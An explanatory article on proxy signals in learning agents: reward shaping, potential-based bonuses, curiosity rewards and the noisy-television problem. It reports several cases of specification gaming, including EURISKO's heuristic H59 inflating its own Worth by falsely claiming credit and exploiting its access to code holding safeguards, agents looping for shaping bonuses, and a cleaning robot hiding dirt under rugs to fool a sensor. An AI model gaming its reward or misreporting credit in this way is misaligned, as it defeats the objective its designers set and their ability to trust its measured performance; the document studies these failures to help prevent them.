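# Designed relevance and salience signals as proxies in learning agents

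## What are designed relevance and salience signals, and why do designers add them?

A learning agent is a program that acts, observes the results, and adjusts its behaviour. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the designer gives the agent a numerical reward after some of its actions, and a training procedure changes the policy to increase the total reward. A designed relevance or salience signal is an additional quantity that the designer adds to mark which states, inputs, experiences or memories the agent should attend to or learn from. Examples include a small bonus for reaching a landmark on the way to a goal and a score that ranks stored memories by how useful they seem.

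Each of these signals is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one the designer wants, which is relevance. An item's relevance is how much it bears on doing the task well. Relevance in turn serves the true objective, the outcome the designer is after, as opposed to what the program measures or rewards.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it or uses it for control. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. Exam results, the usual example, reflect learning fairly well while little depends on them. But a school whose funding depends on them can raise them either by teaching more or by coaching pupils for the exam, and coaching is often easier. The law has several variants, but it doesn't cover every bad proxy. A broken thermometer, for example, gives wrong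 readings without anyone optimising them.

### Why the task reward is not enough

A robot that has to carry a parcel from the front desk of an office building to a room on the fourth floor might receive a reward of 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise. If the trip needs twenty correct moves in a row and the robot has four options at each step, random movement succeeds about once in 4²⁰ (1.1 trillion) attempts. Until the first success, every policy scores zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish better policies from worse ones. A designer can add a few points for reaching the lift so that the robot gets useful feedback much earlier.

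Designers also add these signals because agents collect too much data to process in full. A camera that takes thirty frames a second produces 108,000 frames in an hour, and most of them show nothing relevant to the agent's task. An agent built on a language model can store a record of everything it has done, but only part of that record fits into the text the model reads at any one step. The agent needs a way to select what to process, and the selection has to take little computation.

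The deeper difficulty is that nobody can read relevance off an item by inspecting it. One could define the relevance of a stored memory *m* as a difference in expected performance *J* on the task:

relevance(*m*) = *J*(with *m*) − *J*(without *m*)

Estimating how much each of a thousand memories helps a robot do its task means running the task many times for each memory. The estimate also depends on what else is stored. If two notes record the same door code, removing either one has no effect, but removing both leaves the robot stuck in the corridor. So designers use signals that are easier to measure and usually correlate with relevance, such as how recent an item is, how surprising it was, or whether a human expert looked at it.

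Several of these stand-ins measure salience, which is how strongly an item draws attention or processing, whether or not it is relevant. A flashing advertisement in the lobby is salient to the robot's camera but has nothing to do with the parcel, whereas a small grey room number matters for the delivery and is easy to miss. Surprise, brightness and novelty all measure salience fairly directly, but they help with the task only to the extent that salient things in that environment also matter.

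A designed signal also differs from attention that the agent learns. Many neural networks have an attention mechanism, which computes a weight for each part of the input. The same error or reward that trains the rest of the network trains this mechanism, so no designer has to decide beforehand that room numbers matter. Learned attention can still favor the wrong feature, but the fault then lies in the data or the objective. A designed signal adds the designer's assumption about what matters, which can be wrong even when the data and the objective are fine. A designer can also combine the two by training the attention weights to match a map of where people looked. The map is then the designed signal, and the weights are the network's learned response to it.

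### Where a signal can enter

A designer can put a signal into the parcel robot at five places.

- The reward. The designer pays the robot a bonus each time it enters the right corridor. Adding rewards in this way to speed up learning is called reward shaping.
- The choice of experiences to learn from. The robot stores its past moves and trains on them again later, and the designer has it replay most often the moves whose outcome it predicted worst.
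- The weighting of inputs. The designer supplies a mask that brightens doors and signs in the camera image and dims the rest.
- The retrieval of memories. The robot keeps written notes on earlier trips, and a score based on shared words and recency picks the three that it consults before setting off.
- The assignment of credit, which means deciding which earlier actions deserve credit for an outcome. After a delivery, the designer's rule gives more of the credit to moves made at junctions than to moves along a straight corridor.

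These places differ in how a signal can go wrong. The difference depends on whether the agent's behaviour can raise the signal without serving the task, and whether training rewards the agent for doing so. Both can be true of the corridor bonus. A robot that steps in and out of the corridor collects the bonus each time, and training reinforces the stepping, unless the designer makes leaving subtract as much reward as entering added. Potential-based shaping is the careful version of this. Under the replay rule, the robot's movements affect which moments it predicts badly, but if bad prediction earns no reward, training doesn't push it to seek such moments out. A mask that the designer fixed in advance can be badly chosen, but it doesn't respond to the robot's behaviour.

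### AM and EURISKO

An early, often retold case comes from two programs that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the 1970s and early 1980s. Both chose what to work on using numbers that Lenat had designed to represent how interesting or useful a thing was. Neither was a reinforcement learner in the sense above, since no procedure trained a policy against a reward.

Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), described a program of the same name that generated mathematical concepts. It started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics, rules of thumb that proposed new concepts and tasks. The program had no theorem to prove and no final state to reach, so it relied almost entirely on estimates of interest to choose what to explore. Each concept had a number called Worth. Each proposed task came with one or more reasons, each rated from 0 to 1000 by a small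 formula that Lenat had written by hand for the heuristic that proposed the task. One heuristic proposed loosening any test that objects rarely passed, and rated its reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes. When AM compared 244 random pairs of lists and found only two equal pairs, the rating was 3 × 242/2 = 363.

One overall formula then combined the ratings *Rᵢ* into a priority for the task of performing act *A* on facet *F* of concept *C*, a facet being one slot in the concept's record, such as its list of examples:

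priority = min(1, √(Σ*Rᵢ*²) / 1000) × [0.2·Worth(*A*) + 0.3·Worth(*F*) + 0.5·Worth(*C*)]

Lenat applied the formula to the task of checking the examples of prime numbers. Four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500 give a first factor of 0.648. Worths of 100 for the act, 700 for the facet and 800 for the concept give a second factor of 630. The priority is the product, 408. By default AM took the task with the highest priority and gave it about a tenth of that number in seconds of processor time, or roughly 41 seconds here.

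Lenat acknowledged that his formula for task priority was a first guess with no justification, which he left alone because it worked. He also noted that AM could detect a repeated reason only when the wording was identical, so the same reason phrased two ways raised a task's priority twice. AM was therefore using the number of distinct sentences as a proxy for the strength of the case for a task.

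The individual rules were proxies too. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives a rule that raises the interest of a concept if a normally slow operation runs quickly on it. This rule raised the interest of lists relative to sets, because inserting an item into a list does not require a check for duplicates. Speed is a reasonable hint that a representation is worth studying, but it is not the same as mathematical interest.

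The hints worked at first. In *Evaluating AM* (1978), his thesis chapter on the program's performance, Lenat counted about 200 new concepts that AM had defined, of which some 130 were defensible and about two dozen significant. All but two of the 60 or 70 "losers" ended with Worth ratings far below those of the good concepts. Lenat was judging his own program, so the figures deserve some caution. The losers included chains in which AM composed the operation "Compose" with itself, and then composed the result with itself again. AM did worse as it moved away from set theory. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account based partly on interviews with Lenat, reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10% after the first 200. Lenat's diagnosis was that he had written the heuristics for sets and the program was now applying them to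 numbers. The proxy was being used outside the range where it worked, which explains the decline without any optimisation of the proxy. AM could not rewrite its heuristics or its rating formulas.

Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* described the successor to AM, a program in which each heuristic was itself a concept, with slots and a Worth of its own, that other heuristics could modify. Other things being equal, the program ran the heuristic with the higher Worth. Each record also had a MyCreator slot, which named the person or heuristic that had produced it.

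One of the first heuristics that EURISKO synthesised, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999 out of 1000. Lenat and his colleagues could not at first see what made it so good. They monitored it and found that whenever a rule made a new conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This kind of behaviour was hard to block because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards written in it. Lenat finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

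The paper does not give the rule that converted discoveries into Worth, but the episode makes sense only if the program credited a heuristic for the successful concepts that bore its name. On that reading, the signal entered at credit assignment, and the answer to the first half of the two-part question is yes, because H59 raised its Worth without contributing anything. The answer to the second half is less clear. A high Worth would have helped H59 survive and run more often, which is a kind of reward. But Lenat does not say how H59 arose, and a single lucky mutation would have been enough to produce it, so selection on Worth may have kept the rule without shaping it.

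In another episode from the same paper, EURISKO caught its own mistake. Each heuristic had a quick test for whether it was potentially relevant to a task and a slower test for whether it was truly relevant. EURISKO generalised a heuristic called H12 by replacing an AND with an OR in the quick test. The new version passed the quick test much more often but the slow test no more often than before, so EURISKO deleted it. The difference from H59 seems to be that EURISKO could compare the quick test with the slow one, whereas nothing independent checked the names in the list of discoverers.

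Exploiting a loophole is not always a failure of this kind. EURISKO also designed fleets for a tournament of the war game Traveller, which it won in 1981 and 1982. Lenat weeded out its bad heuristics about every twelve hours of machine time. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and carried 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This is worthless as naval engineering, but Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so winning under the game's rules was the true objective, not a proxy for success in real combat.

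The H59 story is open to question because it fills only one paragraph of Lenat's paper, with no log of the run and no listing of the heuristic. In Johnson's slightly different version, the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and wrote its name into their MyCreator slots. The two versions agree on the essential point, but Johnson wrote his after talking to Lenat, so it is hardly independent evidence. Lenat is the only source for the figure of 999, the difficulty of blocking the trick and the protected code. The source code could provide better evidence. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023) announced that the files had turned up in an archive of the Stanford AI laboratory, and a later update reports that another user has run EURISKO with almost no changes. Nobody appears to have published a check of H59 against that code.

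## When does a bonus for relevant states change what the agent should do?

A bonus like the one for entering the right corridor goes wrong when collecting it is worth more than finishing the task. Whether it is worth more is a matter of arithmetic. Reinforcement learning usually applies a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise its return, which for a series of rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on is

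*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Suppose a designer wants an agent to find a landmark on the way to a goal, and so gives it a bonus of 1 each time it enters the landmark. The agent is standing on the landmark, five steps from the goal, which gives a reward of 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Walking straight to the goal is worth 0.95⁴ × 10, or about 8.15. Stepping off the landmark and back on takes two steps, and doing this forever is worth 0.95 + 0.95³ + 0.95⁵ + …, or about 9.74. The agent should therefore loop instead of going to the goal, and a better learning algorithm would only find the loop sooner.

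A bonus below about 0.84 per entry would have been harmless, because the goal would then be worth more than the loop. That threshold depends on the layout, and it falls to about 0.65 when the goal is ten steps away. A designer therefore needs to know how far away the goal is to tell which bonuses are safe.

Loops of this kind have occurred in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they added a shaping reward for progress towards the goal, the agent rode in circles and collected the reward repeatedly. A circle takes the bicycle towards the goal part of the way and away from it the rest, so circling earns net reward whenever the penalty for moving away is smaller than the reward for approaching. The other standard case is a boat-racing game, which Yang,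 Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning the race, and it circled a small area picking up the same items instead of finishing.

### Why a potential-based bonus leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family of bonuses that can't cause this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which is roughly a guess at how good it is to be there. A move from *s* to *s′* then earns

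*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The bonus adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces the theorem to the example of the circling bicycle and gives the short proof.

Take any path through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the bonuses along it is

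[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(*s*₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(*s*₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(*s*₂) and to every later potential (mathematicians say that the sum telescopes). After *T* steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(*s*_T) shrinks to zero as *T* grows, because γ is below 1. The bonuses therefore add up to −Φ(*s*₀) on every path that starts at *s*₀, whatever the agent does along the way. Averaging over the randomness in the environment and in the policy π gives

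*V′*_π(*s*) = *V*_π(*s*) − Φ(*s*)

where *V* is the expected return without the bonus and *V′* the expected return with it. The shift −Φ(*s*) doesn't depend on π. If one policy beats another from state *s* without the bonus, it beats it by the same margin with the bonus. The same subtraction applies to the value of each action available in *s*, so the best action stays the best.

In the landmark example, let the potential be 1 at the landmark and 0 everywhere else. Stepping off the landmark now gives a bonus of −1, and stepping back on gives 0.95. Looping forever has a discounted return of −1 + 0.95² − 0.95² + 0.95⁴ − 0.95⁴ + …, which is −1. Going to the goal also gives a bonus of −1 on the first step, but its total discounted return is 7.15.

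| Bonus | Loop for ever | Go to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.15 |
| 1 for each re-entry | 9.74 | 8.15 |
| Potential of 1 at the landmark | −1 | 7.15 |

The goal leads by 8.15 in the first and last rows. Single steps around a cycle can earn a large shaping reward under this scheme, as the step back onto the landmark does, but no policy can raise its total by going round again. Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes say a cycle earns no shaping reward, which isn't quite right.

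According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the potential form is also necessary, in the sense that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. So any other bonus does damage in some environment, but not necessarily in the designer's. For example, a flat bonus of 0.5 for entering the landmark isn't potential-based, but it does no harm in either layout above.

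The potential in this proof depends only on the state and stays fixed throughout training, but the second condition can be relaxed. If the potential changes during training, the cancellation still works as long as each step adds the potential's current value when the agent arrives in a state and later subtracts that same value when it leaves, a result that Bahrpeyma attributes to Devlin and Kudenko (2012). The result no longer applies to the original task if the potential depends on the learner's own policy or value estimates. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the potential form to agents that are still learning about their world.

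### What happens when an episode ends

The proof let *T* grow without limit, but most training consists of episodes that stop. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the return of an episode cut off after *H* steps:

shaped return = original return + γᴴΦ(*s*_H) − Φ(*s*₀)

The last state *s*_H depends on what the agent did, so the bonus no longer adds the same amount to every policy. Suppose the designer of the landmark task sets the landmark's potential to 12 and stops every episode after six steps. An agent that loops three times ends on the landmark, and its return is −12 + 0.95⁶ × 12, or −3.18. An agent that goes to the goal gets 8.15 − 12, or −3.85. Looping is again the better choice, even though every bonus is potential-based.

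The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential. With a final potential of zero, looping in the six-step example totals −12, and reaching the goal is again better by the original margin. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies the same correction to bonuses that depend on much more than the current state.

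This is easy to get wrong in code. For instance, a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal is zero at the goal but not where the agent crashes or runs out of time.

### When the task reward is itself a proxy

The theorem is about which policies are optimal under the original reward, before the designer adds the bonus. If that reward is a poor stand-in for what the designer wants, potential-based shaping doesn't correct the problem, because the same poor policy remains optimal.

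In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) deliberately built such a gap into a small environment. A cleaning robot moves on a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and one bin. It can vacuum up a patch and empty it into the bin, carrying one unit at a time, or it can lay a rug over the dirt. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, and the training reward is the change in that count. The true score counts only dirt that reaches the bin. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt with rugs and averaged 24.0 on the sensor and 0 on the true score. The other took dirt to the bin and averaged 23.9 and 3.6. The final sensor readings are nearly the same, but covering gets there sooner because the robot that uses the bin has to empty each patch before it can pick up the next.

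Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, for 500 episodes of 40 steps on one fixed layout. Random exploration seldom found reward, so Osei added potential-based shaping. The potential was minus the distance to the nearest dirt or, when the robot was carrying something, to the bin and then on to the next dirt. The trained agent scored 23 on the sensor and 0 on the true objective. It covered two patches and delivered nothing, although the shaping rewarded a loaded robot for moving towards the bin. The sensor reward already favoured the rug without shaping. Osei doesn't mention setting the potential to zero at step 40, but discounting by 0.95⁴⁰ cuts anything left over to about 13% of its size, so the shaping is unlikely to have caused the failure.

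Osei fixed this by deliberately changing the optimum. A second agent lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and 2 more if it was still holding dirt at the end. This penalty is not potential-based. A potential-based penalty would not have helped, because it would have left the optimum unchanged. The second agent also scored 23 on the sensor, but it used no rugs and delivered two of the four units.

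The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, however, because the second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each of its training batches came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Osei reports one final run for each agent, on the same layout. Osei also describes the second agent as free of abandonment, but reports a cost of 1 for it with no rugs laid, which can only mean that it finished the episode holding dirt. The first agent's figures are slightly inconsistent too, since a reading of 23 from a starting count of 20 requires three cleared cells and Osei's totals account for two. These problems don't affect the main observation that an agent with potential-based shaping ended up with a high sensor score and a true score of zero.

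The penalty worked so neatly because Osei could list every way for dirt to vanish from the sensor: a patch is covered, delivered or still in the robot's hands. In this world the sensor's gain therefore equals the true score plus the number of penalised events, so penalising those events is the same as penalising the gap between proxy and objective. Few designers could write such a list for an environment other than a gridworld.

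### The best policy and the policy that training finds

Even when the task reward is right and the potential is zero at the end, the theorem only covers which policy is best. Designers add a bonus because it can greatly change the policy that a finite training run reaches, without changing which policy is best.

Bahrpeyma summarises a result by Eric Wiewiora (2003) for the simplest learners, which keep a table with one value for each state and action. A learner that receives the potential-based bonus and starts with a table of zeros makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus and starts with Φ(*s*) as its estimate for every action in *s*. If both choose actions by comparing values within a state, they also behave identically. The bonus therefore acts as an initial guess, and the learner corrects a bad guess with enough experience, but a short run may end before then. The equivalence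 is not guaranteed for neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes it for others.

A recent training method for language models shows how wide the gap can be, though its use of the theorem is open to doubt. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a method called DIVER. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. DIVER adds a bonus for answers that differ from the other seven. One version of the bonus measures how little an answer's wording overlaps with theirs, and another measures the share of its formulas that appear in none of them. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.1.

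Hu and colleagues treat the diversity score *d* as a potential over partly written answers and conclude that the bonus preserves the optimal policy. They still clip the score at 0.65, reduce the bonus's weight as training proceeds, and give the bonus only for correct answers. They do this because a model can increase diversity far more easily than correctness on a hard problem, so it may optimize for the bonus during training even if the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

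They tested the last precaution by varying which answers could earn the bonus. When all answers or only wrong answers could earn it, test accuracy fell severely. The answers also grew much longer, because long answers score higher on diversity. Adding a length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems.

The precautions might be needed simply because the theorem doesn't apply. In the paper's derivation, the bonuses over a complete answer of *T* tokens add up to γᵀ*d*(answer), which is the leftover term from the end of an episode. The theorem requires the final potential to be zero, which would have made the total bonus zero for every answer. The proof covers states in which the model still has a token to write, but not the finished answer. For example, ignoring discounting, two correct answers with diversity 0.2 and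 0.6 are equally good without the bonus but worth 1.02 and 1.06 with it, so a policy that always gives the first answer is no longer optimal. The score also depends on the seven other answers from the same model, so it shifts whenever the policy does.

Still, a shifted optimum can't account for much of the damage. Because the weight is 0.1 and the diversity score never exceeds 1, the policy that maximises expected reward when every answer can earn the bonus gives up at most ten percentage points of accuracy on the training problems. Hu and colleagues plot the decline without giving a number, but "severely" suggests a larger drop. A model that writes ever longer wrong answers is also far from the optimum of either reward.

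The way DIVER turns rewards into updates may explain what went wrong. It takes the eight rewards for a problem, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers are wrong. Without a bonus, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the bonus adds 0.03 to the rewards for seven answers and 0.06 to the reward for a more unusual one, the unusual answer gets a score of 2.65 after the division. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones would get the same score without a bonus. On a problem the model can't solve, an unusual wrong answer can therefore be reinforced as strongly as a lone correct answer would be. Reducing the bonus weight to 0.01 wouldn't change the score, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap between rewards. Hu and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it follows from their formula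 and fits their finding that the trouble disappears when wrong answers get no bonus.

Some other methods keep the total reward for an answer the same and only redistribute it among the tokens, for example using attention weights, which raises a different problem.

### The case for bonuses without the guarantee

DIVER's bonus changes the optimum, but the method still did well. Trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model, the version that combined both diversity scores averaged 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for ordinary training without the bonus and 41.8 for the best competing exploration method. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the averages were 58.8, 55.2 and 56.0, in the same order. These gaps are modest, and the main comparison includes no spread across training runs, but it shows no sign that losing the guarantee of an unchanged optimum hurt performance.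 The bonus is clipped and goes only to correct answers, so a correct answer can earn at most 1.065. A policy that maximises the expected reward therefore keeps at least 94% of the best attainable accuracy, and lowering the bonus's weight raises that figure. Many designers would accept that possible loss of accuracy for faster learning.

The guarantee can also remove the information the designer wanted to add. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task that rewards only reaching the goal. When the final potential is zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return, however close the agent came. The bonuses still differ from step to step, which helps a learner that updates after each step but not one that uses only the total return of each episode. The paper therefore keeps non-zero final potentials, accepting a possible change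 in the best policy in return for a stronger effect on learning speed.

Potentials can also be harder to design than direct bonuses, because a potential has to assign a number to every state and plenty of sensible advice doesn't come in that form. "Try an approach the others have not tried" is advice about a set of answers, and "keep the torso upright" is about how a robot should move, wherever it is. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid robot, observes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used direct bonuses, which come with no guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. The reports of faster learning with potentials come mainly from gridworlds and other small systems. Sometimes the designer also wants the bonus to change the optimal policy. If keeping the torso upright reduces strain on the motors, then it is part of the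 true objective, and a bonus whose total is the same for every policy could not express it.

A compromise is to use a direct bonus and fade it out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm by Behboudian and colleagues (2022) that shrinks the bonus during training so that only the task reward counts by the end. Behboudian and colleagues had found that an earlier method for converting bonuses into potential form could change the optimal policy. After the fade, the agent needs enough training to unlearn any loop it learned earlier.

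Yang and colleagues argue, by contrast, that every added reward term gives the policy one more thing to exploit, so sparse rewards are harder to exploit. How much this matters depends largely on whether the designer can detect the exploit. In the landmark task, logging the task reward separately from the bonus is enough, because an agent that loops forever scores zero on the task. The same check would have missed the rugs in Osei's gridworld, where the task reward came from the sensor and both trained agents scored 23.

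## Why do curiosity bonuses draw agents to noise?

A designer has to know which places lead towards the goal to put a bonus on a landmark. Otherwise, they can use an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own observations or predictions. The usual kind is a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for surprise. An agent predicts badly in places it hasn't explored, so rewarding prediction errors tends to send it somewhere new. But it also predicts badly when it watches anything random, no matter how long it has been watching.

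### Salient events in a playroom

An early design limited in advance what could count as surprising. In 2004 Singh, Barto and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put an agent in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks that turned music on and off. They hard-wired changes in light and sound as "salient events". Each time one occurred, the agent received

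*r* = τ × [1 − *P*(event)]

where τ is a constant and *P* is the probability that the agent's own model had given to reaching the event from where it was.

The designers supplied the list of events and this formula, and the agent learned the rest. When the light first came on, the agent began learning a skill for turning it on and a model of where that skill would lead. As both improved, the reward shrank and the agent moved on to another event. It learned to cause easy events first and used those skills to cause harder ones. Making the monkey cry out took 14 steps, because the bell had to ring while the room was dark and the music was on. When only the cry earned a task reward, an agent that also received intrinsic rewards learned the task much faster than one that didn't, on average over 100 repetitions.

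The list of events was meant to suit many tasks, but it suited this one especially well because it included switching the light, starting the music, ringing the bell and the cry itself. The formula also has a weakness that the playroom didn't expose, because its switch always worked. If the switch had worked half the time, a perfect model would have given the event a probability of 0.5, and the agent would have kept earning about τ/2 every time the light came on, however long it trained.

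### Why a perfect model still earns the bonus

Later methods dropped the list and paid for prediction errors of every kind. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the bonus as the surprisal of the next observation *x*ₜ₊₁, given the current observation *x*ₜ and action *a*ₜ:

bonus = −ln *p*(φ(*x*ₜ₊₁) | *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *p* is the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened, and φ condenses an image into a shorter list of numbers, its features. Suppose the agent walks down a corridor and its model gives the next view a probability of 0.5. The bonus for seeing it is then ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). After enough walks, the model gives that view a probability close to 1, and the bonus falls toward zero.

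Now suppose the corridor ends at a screen that shows one of 30 equally likely images. The best possible model gives each image a probability of 1/30, so the bonus is ln 30, about 3.4 nats, on every viewing. In general, the expected bonus under a perfect model is

Σ *p*(*x*) × (−ln *p*(*x*))

which is the entropy of the outcome, the standard measure of how unpredictable it is. More experience can't reduce it, because the model has nothing left to learn.

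The bonus for watching the screen easily outweighs a task reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, watching forever is worth 3.4/(1 − 0.95), or 68, while the reward of 10 at a goal five steps away in the landmark task was worth 8.15. Walking to the goal becomes the better choice only if the designer multiplies the bonus by less than 0.12.

In practice, Burda and colleagues use the squared distance between the predicted features and the real ones, which amounts to surprisal under a bell-curve model of fixed width. The best prediction for the screen is then the average of the 30 images, and the remaining error is their variance. A screen with very different images therefore gives a larger bonus than one with similar images, even if both have 30. Burda and colleagues note that the error can also persist in an environment that isn't truly random, if the model is too simple or the agent can't see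 everything that affects the outcome.

### The television in the maze

The noisy-television problem was already a familiar thought experiment when Burda and colleagues tested it in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When they added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The curves average only three runs, but the slowdown matches the entropy argument's prediction.

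*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* had to add a noisy television to an environment to show the problem, because it hadn't appeared in any of the study's games. Curiosity had worked surprisingly well there. The study trained agents on 48 Atari games without access to the score or any signal that a game had ended. The curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games with one choice of features and in 70% with another. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, each hit makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and harder to predict. Losing all lives resets the wall to a pattern the agent has seen many times. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore has to keep the ball in play, which also earns points.

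Burda and colleagues suggest that surprise is a good proxy for progress in many games because designers place new things along the path to progress to guide players. Seeking novelty therefore often leads to a higher score. They didn't test this explanation, and doing better than random play is a low bar. Their explanation does fit the exceptions, though. In *Pong*, the curious agent prolonged rallies instead of winning points, since a long rally is more varied than a quick win. In a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, curiosity did worse than random play.

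### Taking the noise out of the bonus

One repair is to compute the prediction error only on features that the agent can affect. The designer trains a network to identify the agent's action from the views before and after it. The features the network learns can leave out static on a distant screen, because the static doesn't help identify the action. They can also leave out important things that the agent can't immediately control. The repair fails when the agent holds the remote control. The network then needs information from the screen to distinguish changing the channel from standing still, so the random images stay in the features. Burda and colleagues used such features in one version of their maze agent, and the television slowed that version too.

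Another method, random network distillation, trains a network to match a second network's output on the current observation, instead of training it to predict the future. The second network's random weights never change, so it always gives the same output for the same image, and 30 images eventually become familiar and stop earning the agent a bonus. But Lidayan and colleagues point out that a screen with an endless supply of new images could still keep attracting the agent indefinitely.

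A more direct approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent (Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2022) predicts both the next observation and how much it will vary by chance. Its bonus is the squared prediction error minus a multiple of the predicted variance. This works once the variance estimate is accurate, but until then the agent still gets some bonus for watching noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measured this delay on images of handwritten digits, where a 0 was always followed by the same 0 and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The bonus took about 400 steps to reach zero for both transitions, and before then it was sometimes higher for the random one.

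In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) reward the agent for outcomes that it can't explain even with hindsight, which avoids the need to estimate the amount of noise. In their example, someone who bets that a hidden die shows six and loses couldn't have predicted the result, but can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five. Given that fact and the rules of the game, the loss is no longer surprising.

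One network takes the situation, the action and the outcome, and produces a summary *z* of the luck involved. Another network reconstructs the outcome from the situation, the action and *z*. The bonus is the reconstruction error plus a measure of how much *z* depends on the situation and the action. Without that measure, *z* could copy the outcome, so reconstruction would be perfect everywhere and an unexplored corridor would earn no bonus. *z* can still record which image the television happened to show, since that is pure chance. Recording the view round the next corner would raise the bonus, so the agent has to learn that view instead.

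Jarrett and colleagues tested a hindsight version of the prediction bonus in a small maze where doing nothing covered the view with random pixels. An agent with the ordinary bonus repeatedly chose to do nothing, while one with the hindsight bonus explored as well as it had without noise. They also used *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms and rare rewards, and made the game occasionally repeat the agent's previous action at random. With no task reward, the ordinary version made almost no progress and the hindsight version found most of the rooms. These comparisons used three runs each, and a broader one on ten games used a single run. They also prove that the hindsight bonus disappears for everything the agent has experienced, but only if the networks can represent the right solution and training finds it.

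### Paying for progress instead of error

Hou and colleagues go back to the error itself and reward its decline. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, updates a model of the environment at regular intervals. Let ε⁽ᵏ⁾ be the logarithm of the model's mean squared error on the latest observation after its *k*-th update. The bonus for seeing observation *o* and taking action *a* is

bonus = *g*(*o*, *a*) − ε⁽ᵏ⁾

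where *g* is a separate network that predicts the average log error the model would have made before that update. If the error in a new corridor falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the bonus is ln 0.20 − ln 0.10, or 0.69. If the average error on the screen is 0.25 before and after the update, the agent has made no progress there. Single images still produce small gains and losses, since some lie closer to the prediction than others, but these average out to roughly zero.

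The theory behind the method is weaker than Hou and colleagues suggest. They compare the bonus with information gain, which measures how much new data changes the probability distribution over the model's parameters. Under simplifying assumptions, including independent Gaussian noise, they prove that the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that each is zero when the other is. They therefore call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't show that a larger gain always produces a larger bonus.

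They also argue that *g* is necessary, because comparing against a specific earlier model could give a negative bonus even when the agent has learned something. Their counterexample requires an earlier model that fits the data better than the current one. That can't happen in the version they recommend, where the current model is by definition the best available fit.

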